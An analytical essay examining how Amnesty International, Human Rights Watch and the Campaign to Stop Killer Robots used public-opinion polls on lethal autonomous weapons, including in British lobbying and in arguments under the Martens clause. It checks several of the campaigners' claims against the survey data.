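More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs the technology because its adversaries will have it. That explanation matches the American experiments, but such people may still want a treaty that binds those adversaries too.

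## How have campaigners used the figures, and were they right to?

Amnesty International UK made the clearest British use of the polls in *Killer robots*, a January 2019 press release on the second Ipsos survey. Amnesty reported that 54 per cent of people in the UK opposed the weapons, then quoted the government's October 2018 statement that it opposed any ban that "would prejudice legitimate technological advances". Rasha Abdul Rahim, a senior member of Amnesty's technology team, said that states blocking a ban were "totally out of step with public opinion".

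International campaigners also drew attention to Britain. Human Rights Watch pointed to majorities against the weapons in Russia, the UK and the United States, countries "often identified as most in favor" of such weapons, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that all three had "actively worked against a prohibition". When the third survey came out in 2021, Human Rights Watch listed Britain among the five countries most active in developing and testing weapons with "decreasing levels of human control". Opposition was 58 per cent in Russia, 56 in the UK, 55 in the United States and 53 in both China and Israel. Human Rights Watch called all five figures majorities, but 53 per cent is too close to half to establish a majority in a poll of this size.

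### Was opposition growing?

Amnesty announced "growing public opposition" in its headline. The average across countries had risen from 56 to 61 per cent, but the British figure had fallen from 55 to 54, and Amnesty gave its British readers only the new number. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign from Human Rights Watch, said that public sentiment was "hardening". Human Rights Watch was more careful in the country analysis below her statement, where it acknowledged that some of the increases were within the margin of error and that opposition had fallen in nine countries. Britain was one of the nine, but Human Rights Watch did not name it.

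In 2021 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported a rise from 56 per cent to 62 under the heading "Opposition to killer robots has increased since 2017". Five of those six points had been gained by 2018, when Ipsos also changed its wording. Between 2018 and 2020 opposition rose in only 13 of the 26 countries surveyed both times. Human Rights Watch more accurately described the 2020 results as "nearly the same" as those of 2018. Wareham's comment this time, that sentiment against the weapons "has not diminished", was true of Britain too.

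### Use and development

Amnesty and Human Rights Watch both opened their 2019 releases by saying that three in five people opposed the "development" of the weapons. But Ipsos had asked about the weapons' use in war, and put "Oppose the Use" in its headline. Human Rights Watch printed the full question further down, so an attentive reader could spot the difference. Amnesty did not print the question, and repeated "development" in its summary of the findings.

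The slip from use to development is convenient for the campaigners, because the ban that Amnesty wants covers development and production as well as use, and people who oppose use may still accept development. By 2021 Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had changed their opening lines to say that people opposed "using" the weapons. But the Campaign still claimed that "public awareness of and sentiment against the development of killer robots" remained strong. Ipsos asked about use, not development, and explained the weapons to everyone first, so the answers can't show how many people opposed developing them or had already heard of them.

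Both organisations also misdescribed the reasons people gave. Human Rights Watch wrote that Ipsos had asked opponents what concerned them "the most", and Amnesty wrote that two-thirds were "most concerned" about crossing a moral line. But respondents could tick several concerns, which is why the two shares quoted, 66 per cent for the moral line and 54 per cent for accountability, add up to 120 per cent.

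The 2021 charge against Britain has a similar gap. Ipsos asked only about weapons that need no human intervention, which the British government says it does not have and will not develop. A drone that finds its own targets but waits for a person to approve the strike is under less human control than older weapons, but it isn't fully autonomous. The 56 per cent figure therefore doesn't show whether the public objects to the weapons Britain is building.

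### Was the government out of step?

The claim that the government is "totally out of step" with the public is the most important one and the hardest to support. Ministers also oppose using these weapons, though they define them narrowly. They disagree with Amnesty about a treaty, which Ipsos did not ask about. YouGov did ask, in 2013, and found that 44 per cent of British people favoured a ban, 27 per cent opposed one and 30 per cent were undecided. On that evidence, it is fair to criticise the government for siding with the smaller group, but "totally out of step" is too strong when so many people were undecided.

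The phrase does not fit every other country either. Amnesty named four states that had refused to support negotiations on a treaty. Public opposition to the weapons was 74 per cent in South Korea, 59 per cent in Russia and 52 per cent in the United States, but 41 per cent in Israel, so the Israeli government had no majority to defy.

When Stop Killer Robots published the European YouGov poll of 2019, it acknowledged that YouGov had measured support for working towards a ban, whereas Ipsos had measured opposition to using the weapons. It argued that "the correlation" nonetheless suggested a link between opposing the weapons and wanting European states to lead negotiations. Six countries took part in both polls, so the claim can be checked.

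| Country | Opposed use, 2018 | Supported working towards a ban, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 68% | 80% |
| Hungary | 74% | 78% |
| Spain | 65% | 77% |
| Italy | Under 60% | 75% |
| Belgium | 63% | 71% |
| Germany | 72% | 69% |

Across these six countries, opposition to using the weapons has almost no correlation with support for a ban. The coefficient is below 0.1 whatever Italy's exact figure was, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Germany had the second-highest opposition to use and the lowest support for a ban. Six countries are too few to rule out a connection, and Stop Killer Robots was making a claim about people rather than countries. To test that claim, a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions.

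The table contains a better argument for the campaigners. In five of the six countries, more people supported working towards a ban than had opposed using the weapons. If that were the usual pattern, opposition to use would tend to understate support for a ban, and Amnesty would have understated its case. Britain may be an exception. Support for a ban there in 2013 was well below later opposition to use, although the British question was about signing an agreement, not just working towards one. Nobody has asked a British sample the European question, so the campaigners' inference is plausible but unproven.

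### The polls in British lobbying

British campaigners made little use of the polls when they lobbied the government, although the press releases had featured them prominently. In September 2018 the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a charity in the Campaign, asked its supporters to press their MPs for a ban. The briefing for that appeal, *Killer robots* (Donaldson, Carver and Allde, 2018), listed the backing of Nobel laureates, faith leaders, scientists and 26 states, but did not mention the 2017 Ipsos result.

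The Campaign's British branch, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, also left out the polls. Its *Submission to the 2020 Integrated Review* (2020), written for a government review of defence and foreign policy, argued that a democracy's security strategy must be "a security strategy of the people" and recommended citizens' assemblies, but cited no survey of public opinion. Its *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021) didn't cite the polls either, though it appeared about two months after the third Ipsos release. The supporters it counted were the UN Secretary-General, 30 states, 26 Nobel peace laureates and more than 4,500 AI scientists.

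Campaigners' best opportunity to use the polls came in 2023, when a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into AI in weapon systems. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Two members of the UK campaign, Article 36 (Minor, 2023, *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*) and Drone Wars UK (Burt, *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*), asked the committee to support a treaty. Both cited human dignity, the gaps in existing law and the number of states in favour (around 90 and 87 respectively), but neither cited a poll.

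One possible reason is that the treaty these groups want is narrower than the one the Ipsos question brings to mind. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who was then coordinating Stop Killer Robots, described his position in the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He would prohibit systems that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, but would allow others under rules, including missile defences that fire automatically at whatever matches a radar signature. Ipsos respondents who opposed "lethal autonomous weapons systems" could not make that distinction. Lord Hamilton, a Conservative on the committee, later complained in the Lords that Stop Killer Robots' objections did not apply to Phalanx, a gun that defends Royal Navy ships and can pick and shoot its own targets. A campaigner who had relied on the 54 per cent would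 have had to explain whether those respondents objected to Phalanx.

The committee called on ministers to "seek, establish and retain public confidence and democratic endorsement", according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. But in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of its report, the committee inferred public concern from media interest in its inquiry, which is much weaker evidence than a survey. When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, none of the first 14 speakers cited a poll (Hansard, 2024). Lord Lisvane, the committee's chairman, said that any autonomous weapon capability needed democratic endorsement, and the Bishop of Newcastle agreed. Lord Holmes wanted public engagement like that of the Warnock commission on IVF.

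Before a meeting on autonomous weapons, the all-party parliamentary group on AI asked its own members whether British forces should be "fully utilising" them, and the answers split almost evenly between the four options (APPG AI, 2023). This survey, which parliamentarians had seen, did not measure public opinion, but it suggests that campaigners could not assume agreement even among people interested enough to join the group.

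More recent exchanges seem to have followed the same pattern. In June 2025 the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours asked whether regulation was adequate, and the armed forces minister began his answer with the government's plans to combine crewed and autonomous systems (Hansard, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). A year later the Conservative peer Baroness Helic said autonomous weapons might be as significant a threshold as the arrival of nuclear arms. She warned that, unlike nuclear arms, they are cheap, scalable and hard to contain (UK Defence Journal, *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns*, 2026).

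### What the government said about polling

The government does not appear to have answered the Ipsos polls directly. It came closest in its reply to the Lords committee, which was disappointed that the Ministry of Defence was not working to understand public attitudes, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*. The ministry wrote in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that it was "not widespread practice within Defence" to consult or poll the public at large. It preferred to consult experts and civil society, and to study research by others, such as a government survey on attitudes to data and AI in general.

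The Ministry of Defence had produced no polls of its own, which weakens any complaint that campaigners relied on imperfect ones. But its case against a ban was based on the fear that hostile states would use a treaty to restrain Britain while they continued to build irresponsible weapons, not on public opinion. The Ipsos results don't address that fear, since someone who dislikes the weapons can also share it. A poll would be more useful to both sides if it asked whether people would want Britain to join a treaty that Russia had refused to sign.

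### The public conscience

Human Rights Watch went further and used opinion polls as legal evidence. Its August 2018 report, *Heed the Call*, relied on the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. Under the modern version, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people in cases that no treaty covers still have the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

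No treaty specifically covers fully autonomous weapons, so Human Rights Watch argued that the Martens Clause applies to them. It said that a machine violates the clause's principles of humanity if it kills without compassion or an understanding of the value of human life. The clause also refers to public conscience, which Human Rights Watch took to mean widely shared beliefs about right and wrong. It treated polls as one sign of those beliefs, alongside the stated views of governments, scientists and religious leaders, and argued that if most people find the weapons abhorrent, that counts towards prohibiting them.

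Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens clause. Some think a weapon can be illegal because it fails the standard the clause sets, while others think the clause only restates that customary law still binds states where treaties don't cover an issue. Britain took the narrower view before the International Court of Justice in 1995, when it argued that the clause did not by itself make nuclear weapons illegal. A British government that still held this view could accept every figure in the Ipsos surveys and deny that they had any legal effect.

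Even on the broader reading, a short survey answer is weak evidence of conscience. Campaigners had linked polls to a ban since at least June 2013, when the University of Massachusetts Amherst publicised an American survey in *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013). Horowitz had the Martens clause in mind when he designed his experiments, in which Americans' answers changed with the scenario. He concluded that people should be modest in their claims about how the public sees a technology it hardly knows. Moral convictions should vary less than that between scenarios. They should also last more than two years, but French opposition fell by 12 points between 2018 and 2020.

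Human Rights Watch can reply that it never based its argument on polls alone, and that the Martens Clause refers to the public conscience in general. On that reading, a bare majority in Britain matters less than the majorities that opposed the weapons in 26 of 28 countries in 2020. But Human Rights Watch noted that the samples in ten of those countries represented richer people with better internet access. South Africa was the only African country in the survey.
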